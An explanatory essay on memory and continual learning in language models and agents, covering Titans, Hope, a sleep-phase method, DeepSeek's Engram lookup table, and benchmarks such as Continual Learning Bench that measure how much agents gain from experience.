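The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, kept the reading by similarity and dropped the controlled writing. It stores a key and a value for every token and overwrites none of them. During training, a GPU can process all the tokens of a text at once, because it doesn't have to finish one token before starting the next. But the transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons per attention head and layer, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion.

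### Was attention already memory's convolution?

There is a good case that attention was a built-in structure for memory. It shares weights, as convolution does, and assumes that a network can find what it needs from the past by matching content. It also made recall over long texts practical, and it still gives small models a large advantage. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) tested how well a transformer and four networks without attention extracted facts from documents. On documents of the US Food and Drug Administration, the transformer scored 67.3% and the best of the other four 41.9%. On a test built from web pages, the gap was smaller, at 71.4% against 65.9%. The group calls attention a "perfect" memory because it keeps every past token, and does not expect networks that compress the past into a table to beat it as models and datasets grow.

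The comparison breaks down because convolution narrows the set of solutions a network can reach, whereas attention removed a restriction. A recurrent network has to select what to keep as it processes a text, before it reaches the parts that determine what will be needed. In this respect, the change from recurrent networks to attention is more like the change from convolutional networks to vision transformers, or from designed memory to a raw log. Attention also requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, while a convolutional network's computation grows in proportion to the size of the picture. In addition, attention can only use text within the context window.

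Within the context window, attention does for memory roughly what convolution did for vision, though in a different way. Language models have no comparable mechanism for moving information from the window into their weights. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues compare them to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the last few moments but form no new lasting memories.

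### Catastrophic forgetting

Further training would move information into the weights, but it tends to damage what a network has already learned. A unit with two weights shows why. Suppose it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), using the weights (1, 1). It then trains on a new example, in which the correct output for (1, 0) is 3. Only the first weight affects this output, so gradient descent raises that weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. With the weights (3, 1), the unit gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one.

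The weights (3, −1) would satisfy both examples, so the unit had enough capacity. Training on both examples together would have found these weights, but training on the new example alone did not push the weight on the right to change. In a large network, each weight serves many pieces of knowledge, so a few hundred steps on new material can harm unrelated abilities.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, says that researchers first saw this effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence it is worse in larger language models. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this is expensive because the old examples make up most of the model's training data. They can also freeze the network and train only small added layers, a method called LoRA. The article compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook,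 which are fine for amending recipes, but it would take an unwieldy number of them to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

The training algorithm also forgets. Most optimizers move the weights along a running average of recent gradients. *Nested Learning* points out that about 99% of this average comes from the last 43 steps with the usual setting. After a few hundred steps on a new task, the optimizer has no record of which weight changes would hurt performance on the old one.

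### Titans: a memory that trains itself while reading

Titans adds a small fully connected network, the memory module, to a language model with attention. The module's weights change as the model reads. For each token, the module goes through these steps:

1. It turns the token's vector into a key k and a value v, using weight tables that stay fixed after the model's main training.
2. It passes the key through the memory network M and measures the squared distance between the output and the value, ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².
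3. It computes the gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, which gives the change in the memory's weights that would reduce the error fastest. A large gradient means that the memory did not expect this pair, so the designers call it surprise.
4. It updates the memory's weights.

The update has two lines:

S(t) = η · S(t−1) − θ · ∇ℓ

M(t) = (1 − α) · M(t−1) + S(t)

Here θ sets how strongly new surprise changes the memory, η sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over, and α sets how fast old content fades. Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0 and has to link the key 1 to the value 1. The gradient is −2, so with θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and no fading, the weight rises to 0.5. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is only −1 and contributes 0.25, but half of the earlier update carries over and adds another 0.25. The weight reaches 1, which stores the pair. Earlier surprise carries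 over because what follows a surprising event may be worth remembering even if it isn't surprising itself.

During its main training, the model learns how to set η, θ and α for each token. Mem0's developers wrote down in advance what kinds of facts to extract, whereas Titans learns through gradient descent what to store and what to let fade. The form of the update rule builds in the prior that surprising things are worth keeping.

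The model reads from the memory by passing a query through it without changing any weights. In the version that did best on long texts, the model splits the text into segments and queries the memory for each one. It places the output in front of the segment as extra tokens, applies attention only to those tokens and the segment, and updates the memory with the result of attention.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. On eight tests of language and common sense, it averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. In the hardest version of a test that hides one item in 16,000 tokens of text, it found the item 95.2% of the time, while three recurrent networks never did. Every part of the update rule contributed. On a long-text test, the memory module alone scored 92.7%, but 85.6% without fading and 87.1% without the carry-over.

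Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni left a plain transformer out of the hidden-item comparison, though attention can easily handle 16,000 tokens. An independent reimplementation, *Titans Revisited* (2025), confirmed that the memory makes up for information the model loses by cutting text into segments. Larger segments improved accuracy but needed much more computing. With the rest of the network frozen, updating the memory alone did not let the model learn anything useful while it was running.

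What Titans' memory module learns disappears when the context ends, and the next conversation starts from the original memory weights. Titans is therefore a substitute for attention that takes less computation on very long texts, but it does not give a model continual learning.

### Hope: blocks that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, from an overlapping group at Google, observes that a transformer updates at only two speeds. The contents of attention change with every token, and the weights never change after training. The group proposes adding speeds in between. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say they aim to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

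In a transformer, a fully connected block follows each attention layer. The new design replaces it with a chain of such blocks. Each block collects corrections to its weights over a stretch of tokens and applies them all at the end. If three blocks had stretches of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens would change the fastest block 1,000 times, the middle one 100 times and the slowest 10 times. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly, while the slow one keeps information that has persisted. When an update erases something from one block, another may still hold it, and training can pass it back. Only the blocks that have reached the end of their stretch need updating, so few weights change at any one time.

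The Hope model puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. Its keys, values, and learning and fading rates come from small memories that also change during reading, whereas Titans produces keys and values with fixed weight tables. A variant, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention and changes only the blocks behind it.

A Hope model with 1.3 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, averaged 58.0% on the same eight kinds of test, against 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans. Removing the chain of blocks from Hope lowered its reasoning accuracy by only 0.8 points, so most of its lead had other sources. The table shows how often, in percent, small models found items in 16,000 tokens of text.

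| Model | A number | A random identifier | One key among many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.2 | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| Hope-Attention | 94.4 | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Hope | 78.2 | 24.8 | 14.8 |
| Titans memory without attention | 75.4 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| RWKV-7, a recurrent network | 12.6 | 5.8 | 9.6 |

Hope beats the other networks that compress the past, but attention beats Hope by a wide margin when many similar items compete. Adding blocks of different speeds to a model with attention made almost no difference on these tests, which is unsurprising because the whole text was in the window and a second memory was unnecessary.

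The design shows its advantage on longer texts. On BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through long texts, Hope kept its accuracy up to 10 million tokens, while Titans' accuracy dropped quickly after a million. GPT-4 and other large models failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. But the group first trained Hope on the benchmark's tasks and tested the large models without that training, and it says Hope's accuracy can drop sharply without it.

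To test continual learning, the group took Llama 3 models with three and eight billion weights, turned their fully connected blocks into blocks that update at different speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort short texts into categories that arrived in groups, such as 77 kinds of customer request to a bank. Hope sorted them more accurately than the same Llama models without the change. It also beat elastic weight consolidation, an older method that protects the weights earlier tasks depend on most.

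The most informative test uses two languages that the model had barely seen in training: Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China, and Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesian New Guinea. The model studies material about a language in its context and then translates phrases into English, which are scored by matching strings of characters. When the model studied each language on its own, Hope did as well as or better than ordinary in-context learning. When it studied one after the other before being tested on both, ordinary in-context learning fell almost to the model's level before any study. Hope's result improved with each additional speed of block, and with three it nearly matched what ordinary in-context learning had achieved on one language at a time.

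The group published these scores only as points on a graph, so there is no exact figure behind "nearly". The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative from research on agents, a model with a searchable log. Ordinary in-context learning loses a language either because the material has left the window or because the model no longer uses it well, and an agent with such a log could look the lessons up again. The result shows that weights updated at several speeds can hold two languages at once, but leaves open whether a model needs them for that.

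### A sleep phase

Hope can postpone forgetting, but its blocks have a fixed number of weights, so new knowledge eventually has to overwrite old knowledge. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, address this by giving the model more weights over time. Google announced the method in October 2026 in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. A group from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland was working on a similar idea and published *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* eight days before the Google paper, according to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It's About to Put Models to Sleep*.

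During sleep, the model takes in no new text. Its designers divide the phase into consolidation and dreaming. Consolidation happens whenever a fast block is about to update its weights and so may lose what it holds:

1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and freezes the rest.
3. It trains the new weights until the model with the update makes the same predictions as the model without it, on text that the two versions generate. It also gives the updated model the opening of a text by the old one and rewards it for continuing in a similar way, in meaning and in wording.
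4. It applies the fast block's update, clears any weights that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps, and switches on the new weights in the slower block.

If a block updates every 1,000 tokens and its slower neighbour every 10,000, the slower one receives ten of these additions before its own update. The old weights don't change, so consolidation can't overwrite what they store. In practice, the designers build the spare weights into the model from the start and switch them on as needed, so the supply is finite.

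In dreaming, the model writes its own training material. Given a document, it generates several texts about it, with a random part of the network switched on to mix in unrelated knowledge. The program keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few chosen at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy then does better on a test, the model is rewarded for the text that copy was trained on, so it learns to write more useful texts. This part extends SEAL, a method other researchers published in 2025.

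One test measured the percentage of questions about a passage that the model could answer after training on it, without the passage in view.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep with four speeds of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain comes from letting the model write its own training texts, which SEAL already did. The rest of the sleep method adds two to three points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 passages taught the model practically nothing, though it could easily answer with the passage in its context window. This shows how hard it is to get facts into weights by training on the raw text.

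Consolidation alone also raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%. Distillation without the added weights or imitation rewards reached 76.6%. The sleep method's lead over distillation is less than one of the competition's 30 problems. On only eight abstract puzzles, which the researchers had preselected as solvable, a model with one billion weights scored 80% with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL.

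The group also repeated the test with Manchu and Kalamang, and three stages of consolidation again nearly matched the results for each language on its own. This time it also compared two other methods, fine-tuning on the languages and compressing documents into a reusable cache. Both forgot at least one language so badly that they did worse on it than ordinary in-context learning.

### Engram: a lookup table for fixed phrases

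The Chinese AI company DeepSeek also built a memory into the network, but this one stays fixed after training. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that language models waste computation on recognising stock phrases. A model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" needs about six layers to go from representing the country Wales to representing the person, in an example they take from earlier work. A lookup table could supply the same information in one step.

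The Engram module takes the last two and the last three tokens at each position and fetches vectors for both combinations from a table. The table can't have a row for every combination. Even after the program merges variants such as upper and lower case, the vocabulary has about 98,000 entries, which allows nearly ten billion pairs and almost a quadrillion triples. Engram therefore uses a hash function, which turns any combination into a row number. Different combinations sometimes share a row, so Engram applies eight hash functions to each one, and two combinations rarely share a row under all eight. A gate then compares the fetched vectors with the model's current internal state and closes if they don't fit the context.

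To test whether a table is a better use of weights than more processing, the group trained two models, each with 26.7 billion weights, on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which have many parallel blocks and use only a few for each token. The standard model had 72 blocks. The other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion weights this freed into an Engram table. Each used 3.8 billion weights per token. The Engram model scored 60.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 57.4% for the standard one, and 55.9% against 50.9% on a set of reasoning tasks. On a test with several questions that each required finding a different item in a long text, it scored 97.0%, against 84.2% for the standard model.

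The reasoning gain was larger than the knowledge gain, which suggests that the table frees the other layers for harder processing. In line with this, the fifth layer of the Engram model resembled about the twelfth layer of the standard one. In smaller models, the best share of spare weights for the table was 20% to 25%, and it hardly changed when the computing budget tripled. A table that used all the spare weights would be useless without processing, and in the group's curves, performance worsens once the table's share grows too large.

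Engram is the design in this group that most resembles convolution. It assumes that much of the information a model needs about a token depends only on the token's immediate neighbours, and it applies the same table at every position. The original version also passed the result through a small convolution four tokens wide. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek uses Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but removed the convolution, while a Qwen model with the same kind of memory kept it.

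Engram can't store what a user said yesterday, because its table doesn't change during use. The fixed table also makes it efficient to run. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the system can compute them in advance and keep the table in ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on the GPU. With a table of 100 billion weights, this slowed the model by less than 3%.

### What it costs to update weights in use

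Titans, Hope and the sleep phase lack that advantage. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay optimistic about such methods, lists their drawbacks. The model has to compute gradients while it is in use, which an ordinary model never does after training, and store a running record of past surprise as large as the memory itself.

The larger problem is that each user ends up with different weights. A company serves a language model cheaply by loading one set of weights and multiplying it with the data of many users at once. If every user has a separate set, the computer has to load and multiply each one separately. With two bytes per weight, a private copy of an eight-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes, and copies for a thousand users take 16 terabytes, whereas a raw log of a million tokens takes about four megabytes. Titans would be easier to serve than Hope, because it changes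 only its memory module, while almost all of Hope's weights can change in a session. According to the essay, the earliest uses will probably be updates that a company computes once and shares among many users, or private models for firms that can afford them.

But the state of Titans or Hope stays the same size as the text gets longer, whereas a transformer's store of keys and values grows with every token. In a very long session, learning in the weights could end up using fewer computing resources than attention.

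Changing a model's weights also makes safety testing harder. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that once a model keeps learning after its release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". A change in eight billion weights is also hard to read, unlike a memory file, which a developer can reread and edit.

The results for Titans, Hope and the sleep phase all come from models with at most eight billion weights, and the models trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion. The roboticist Chris Paxton compared those sizes with estimates of around a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and judged Hope far from useful on anything but toy tasks. The results also don't show how the advantage changes with scale. The best Titans model led a transformer of its own size by 4.6 points at 340 million weights, 3.0 at 400 million and 3.9 at 760 million. Hope's lead was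 2.2 points at 760 million weights and 4.7 at 1.3 billion, but the larger models had also trained on more than three times as much text. These are too few points to fit scaling exponents like those for force fields. Engram, which doesn't learn in use, is the only one of these designs that has been tested in published work at tens of billions of weights and used in released models.

Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that *Nested Learning* was not a breakthrough. He said the idea was already around and the method probably reduces forgetting only a little. He also said that a system with several learning processes at once is hard to control, because when something goes wrong it is hard to tell which process caused it. He objected, too, that people still prepare the model's data, whereas a system that learned as people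 do would collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and absorb the answer without losing older knowledge. Google's tests measured forgetting but did not check whether Hope could pick up new skills in realistic settings.

The lead designer, Ali Behrouz, was hardly more confident. When an investor asked how far the work had come towards continual learning, he said that what he had presented might be enough, "but I doubt that". The sleep phase, which came later, partly answers Liu's objection about data. The model now writes its own training texts, but people still choose the passage it studies and the test used to judge those texts.

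## Do agents with memory improve over a long series of tasks?

An agent can recall every fact in its history and still do its fiftieth task no better than its first. Recall tests such as LoCoMo check whether an agent can find a fact in one history, and Google's tests of Hope check how much a model forgets. In Snorkel AI's interview *Benchtalks #3* (2026), the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa says coding agents reread the same files at the start of every session. A programmer who has done one or two jobs in the same code roughly understands it and stops exploring.

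To test whether an agent learns over a series of tasks, researchers compare an agent that remembers earlier tasks with the same agent starting each task afresh. They need this comparison because scores may rise only because the later tasks are easier, or be high because the model was good at such tasks from the start. They also have to choose tasks in which remembering earlier ones could help.

### Measuring what experience adds

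*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of tasks, and the tasks in each sequence share something that the agent can't know beforehand and has to discover. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

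In another sequence, the agent maps radio channels from 90 scans. Transmitters go silent for long stretches, so an agent that remembers earlier scans can report a channel that the current scan doesn't show. The other four sequences involve repairing software in one codebase, estimating patients' survival from a series of clinical studies, forecasting furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses.

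The group runs every system twice, once with everything it carries forward and once with a complete reset after each task. The gain on task t is

g(t) = reward with history − reward after a reset

Both runs use the same model on the same task, so task difficulty and the model's general ability largely cancel out. To compare different kinds of task, the group divides the average gain by the largest possible gain. Suppose an agent with a limit of 15 queries uses 9 when it starts afresh, for a reward of 0.4, and 3 when it has its history, for a reward of 0.8. If the best possible reward is 1, it has gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.6, or 67%.

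Two or three experts in each field judged whether the tasks were realistic and whether experience should help with them. But the benchmark doesn't yet have human scores, so nobody knows how much of the possible gain a person would achieve.

### The leaderboard

The leaderboard compares full context with several other ways of retaining past information. Mem0 supplies its ten most relevant facts at each step. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes and sees them at the next step. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after every task. Claude Code and Codex work in one continuous conversation with compaction.

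The table gives the results shown on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November 2026. A reward of 0% matches the performance of GPT-5.4 with no memory, and 100% is the best possible score. The cost is for one run through all six sequences.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
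| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13 |
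| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15 |

Every system gained something from experience, but less than a quarter of what was possible. The top system made most of its gains on the sales forecasts and the radio channels, and almost none on the clinical studies, the codebase or poker.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Full context earned the highest reward with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the notepad earned more with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Full context also gained more than the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, but it gained less than the notepad with Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than Mem0 with GPT-5.4. Mem0 still finished below full context because it started from a lower score. In the paper, whose figures differ somewhat from the leaderboard's, Mem0 and full context both gained about 20% with GPT-5.4, with margins of error of six and nine points. The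 evidence against ACE is stronger, since it cost the most and gained the least of any system using GPT-5.4.

The sequences also favour full context because they run from only 12 to 120 tasks, so keeping everything is often still practical. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, acknowledges that tasks of medium length may not have shown the limits of plain context. People do hundreds or thousands of tasks in a job, and the group plans longer sequences.

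Stronger models did not always learn more. Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than Gemini 3 Flash. The leaderboard has no model newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its other benchmarks. According to Asawa, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable, managing its own memory, had beaten systems built on Opus or Sonnet on this benchmark, but that is Anthropic's own measurement and isn't on the leaderboard.

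### Why agents hold on to wrong beliefs

When the database changes halfway through, the agent receives a message that a migration has taken place, and its failed answers confirm this. Many models still kept using the old structure. Asawa's explanation is that a model treats an early pattern as the thing to learn and then fails to revise it, because developers have not trained models to make such revisions.

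Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk by Asawa, describes two other failures. In the sales task, an agent decided from its score that its forecast had been too high, and lowered it. It then decided the new forecast was too low and went back to the first instead of choosing a number in between. In the clinical task, an agent with a notepad dismissed relevant definitions of patient groups because it thought they belonged to a different study.

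The group measured the two kinds of failure by splitting the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has had no feedback about the new situation and can benefit only from older knowledge that still applies. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, when the agent can use feedback to adapt. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability but adapted less well. Full context and Claude Code had the most plasticity. With GPT-5.4, full context had almost no stability, so it had to learn each new version of a task almost from scratch.

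An audience member at the talk asked why plain context should beat an agent that can edit its own memory files. Asawa's intuition was that the agent may trust what it has written down, which makes a file harder to correct than a raw conversation, and that the extra processing may fill the context with irrelevant material. This explanation fits the notepad's low plasticity, but nobody has tested it directly on the benchmark.

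*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) calls its main finding experience-following. An agent that retrieves a record of its own work on a closely similar task tends to give a similar answer, whether the old answer was right or wrong. If the agent then saves its new answer, the same mistake can end up in two records, and both can mislead it later. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SLICE-Mem* that better search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the bad record.

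Repeated rewriting can also make an agent's memory worse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a study in which a language model kept consolidating an agent's notes. The notes helped at first but became less useful as the rewriting continued, until the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. The survey attributes the harm to the total amount of rewriting rather than to any single bad entry. A benchmark of a few dozen tasks could end while such a memory still looks useful.

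### When earlier work can be reused

Memory can help only if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls this by building two kinds of task stream for coding, research, and language understanding and reasoning. In a compositional stream, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a function that converts dates and later need it in a larger program. In a naive stream, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful.

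AgentCL then measures three things, which the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes as acquisition, reuse and transfer:

- During a first pass through the stream, the agent adds to its memory as it works, and its scores show how much it learns along the way.
- With the memory frozen, the agent faces the material again, which shows whether it kept what it learned and can use it.
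- On held-out tasks that were not in the stream, its scores show whether the lessons generalise. In the coding part, Shu and colleagues take the stream from one collection of problems, BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro, and held-out tasks from another, HumanEval-Pro.

The memory designs were hard to tell apart on naive streams but differed more clearly on compositional streams, mainly in how well they picked up new lessons. On naive streams and held-out tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. Shu and colleagues built a memory called MemProbe to find out which parts of a design matter. It stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before they become lasting memories.

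A test in which old solutions keep recurring will therefore overstate the benefit of memory, and a test made of unrelated tasks will make it look useless. Real jobs fall in between. Task order also matters. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system in *LifeMem* (2026) scored 44.1 when related tasks came one after another and 39.6 when the same tasks came in random order. Storing new records of each kind in batches of five recovered a little under half of the loss.

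*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows how lessons can interfere with one another. Its agent repaired code over 12 rounds with recurring families of problems, and saved a new skill only after running tests on it. One comparison kept the stored skills the same and changed only which ones the agent could retrieve. Limiting retrieval to skills from the same family of problems raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further pairs of runs, this design beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than a memory that was never updated, even though its skills had passed their tests. *AdMem* (2026) also found that stored procedures often hurt when they came from tasks too unlike the current one, but helped when similar situations returned.

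Dividing tasks into families is built-in structure, so the result is some evidence that structure helps over a series of tasks, even where it does little for recall. But the benefit depends on having the right families. The code-repair test was designed so that families recurred, whereas an agent in a varied job would have to work out for itself which tasks belong together.

Makers of memory systems have reported moderate gains. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) built its memory from about 40 training tasks in each of two simulated environments, one for household chores and one for online shopping, then froze it before testing on new tasks. It reports gains of 7.0 and 7.5 points over an agent without memory. The gains varied by type of task, and a retrieved routine could interfere when the model could already do the task without it. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five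 fields, working through the subtasks in order usually helped, but the size of the gain varied widely by model and field.

*Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) gives one indication of how much better the lessons could be. An agent that kept free-form notes on its attempts improved by 4.6 percentage points, and one that also saved code improved by 2.8. With information about the structure of the particular character it had to draw, the agent improved by 24.4 points. That information is close to a partial answer, so notes from other characters could hardly match it. Still, the agent could use good structural information when it had it, and its own notes supplied little of it.

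### Thirty hours on an island

All these agents had a task and a score, but the agents in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) had neither. Each was a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, connected to a body on a small simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it nothing particular to do. Thirteen copies, all called Eko, spent thirty hours there.

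Every hour, the program cleared each agent's context and put every object on the island back in its original place. Only the agent's files were kept. Each agent had a log of events, which it added to without changing old entries, and a file of general knowledge, such as techniques, routes and beliefs about how the world worked. It could also save other notes and small programs. The files grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything.

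The agents stacked towers, drew patterns, tried bowling and ran experiments. They learned, for example, that throwing the rock hard creates extra cubes. Twelve of the thirteen recorded how to combine jumping and moving to reach higher ground. The one agent that didn't record it never stood on a raised platform in thirty hours.

The researchers then gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and compared them with agents new to the island. The agents that had played generally did better. To check that the files were responsible, the researchers edited them. The agent got worse at a goal when they deleted its entries on the technique that goal needed, and it improved when they deleted a false belief. These edits are stronger evidence than a rising score because they tie a particular gain to a particular note. The false belief is also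 an example of experience-following, since the agent acted on it until the researchers removed it.

The agents sometimes corrected such notes themselves. One had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed on the ground. It later succeeded by trying from a greater height, then used the rock to climb. Agents on Continual Learning Bench rarely revised their beliefs in this way. One possible reason is that Eko lost nothing by testing an old assumption, whereas an agent limited to 15 queries uses some of them on every test.

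The play study is limited to one small world whose rules never change, and the final goals were set on the same island. It also compares play to having no experience, so it doesn't show that play teaches more than assigned practice would.

Practice helped much less in a more complicated game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a board game. A run normally has ten playthroughs, and the agents know that only the last two count, so they can use the others to experiment. Their notes are the only way to keep specific information when compaction shortens the context. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the agents learned from experience. The island's techniques were mostly single facts that fit in a line of text, whereas a board game requires judgement about many interacting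 choices, which is harder to write down. The test can't distinguish between agents writing bad notes and agents being unable to use good ones.

### Simulated workdays and released agents

*SCLATE* (2026) simulates something closer to ordinary work, with 346 rounds of tasks over 30 workdays. It runs existing agent programs, including Claude Code and Hermes, with ten models. For every model, each kind of memory led to a higher score than no memory. Adding a separate system such as Mem0 to the agent program's own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. Eight of those were with Hermes, whose own notes and skills work well. No memory system was best for all the models.

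This result favours designed memory more than the one from Continual Learning Bench, where the simplest method earned the highest reward. The tasks differ, and so does the baseline, because SCLATE adds memory to an agent program that already manages its own notes. Thirty simulated days is also a short time compared with months of real work, in which projects change, colleagues leave and old instructions expire.

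It is also hard to tell how much of a gain comes from memory. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, Hermes scored 59.8% and Claude Code 46.0%, each using only its built-in memory. The researchers traced the difference to Hermes's tools for managing skills and to a rule that makes the agent check its work after using a tool. The rule has nothing to do with memory, but a comparison of whole systems can't separate its effect from that of the skill tools. With most other models, the gap narrowed or reversed.

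Releasing a new model changes even more at once. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a post on the personal blog monkfrom.earth, Anthropic's announcement of the model reported that the same memory system helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. If stronger models get more out of the same simple memory, developers have less reason to build an elaborate one. But Fable 5 may have written better notes, or it may have made better use of its notes. Swapping notes between the two models, as Peng did with the stores of Mem0 and Zep, would separate these explanations.

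## Does the case of vision carry over to memory?

On Continual Learning Bench, agents gained less than a quarter of what they could have gained from experience. AI developers and commentators disagree about how to close the gap. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and AlexNet co-creator Ilya Sutskever, who now heads Safe Superintelligence, see the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thinks AI may need one or two more big ideas. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, his colleague Sholto Douglas, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, think longer contexts, better software around the models and more scale may be enough.

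Vision offers a way to test these positions. Convolution was worth building in because four things held at the time. The list is a reconstruction from the evidence on vision, not an argument that any of these people has published:

1. People knew a regularity of images in advance. Nearby pixels belong together, and a cat is a cat wherever it appears.
2. Data and computing were too scarce for a network to learn that regularity from examples.
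3. Training from random weights did not find solutions that use the regularity, although a fully connected network can represent them.
4. The constraint ruled out few good solutions. Convolutional networks still matched vision transformers after training on 4 billion pictures.

If the same conditions hold for an agent that works for months, it needs a built-in memory structure at today's budgets. If no one knows of a regularity in long histories, developers have nothing to build in. If examples are plentiful, or training alone finds a good way of remembering, structure only saves effort. And if a structure rules out good solutions, it will help at first and hurt performance later, as Sutton predicts in his essay.

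### Regularities in a long history

Long histories have regularities. Recent events matter more often than old ones. Each step uses only a small part of the history, usually one that resembles the current question. Some things, such as the state of a task, change by the hour, while others, such as a client's taste, may take years to change.

These tendencies have many exceptions. A cat shifted within an image is almost always still a cat, but a user who asks in September where she lived in February needs an old fact that a newer one has replaced. Attention and keyword search already find things by content, so developers don't need to add new structure for that.

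Hassabis has argued that only a small share of a history matters. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that a more efficient context would keep only the important things, as the brain does. Three months later, in Y Combinator's *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, he said that developers now put everything into the context window, including unimportant or wrong things. He added that even with a perfect store of tens of millions of tokens, finding what matters for the decision at hand would still take work.

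People know in advance that few items will matter, but not which ones. Convolution doesn't require that knowledge, because it fixes only which pixels a unit combines, and training determines what the unit detects. A memory that stores only important items has to select them by content in advance, and fact extraction lost accuracy at this step. A raw log avoids the selection but has to be searched each time.

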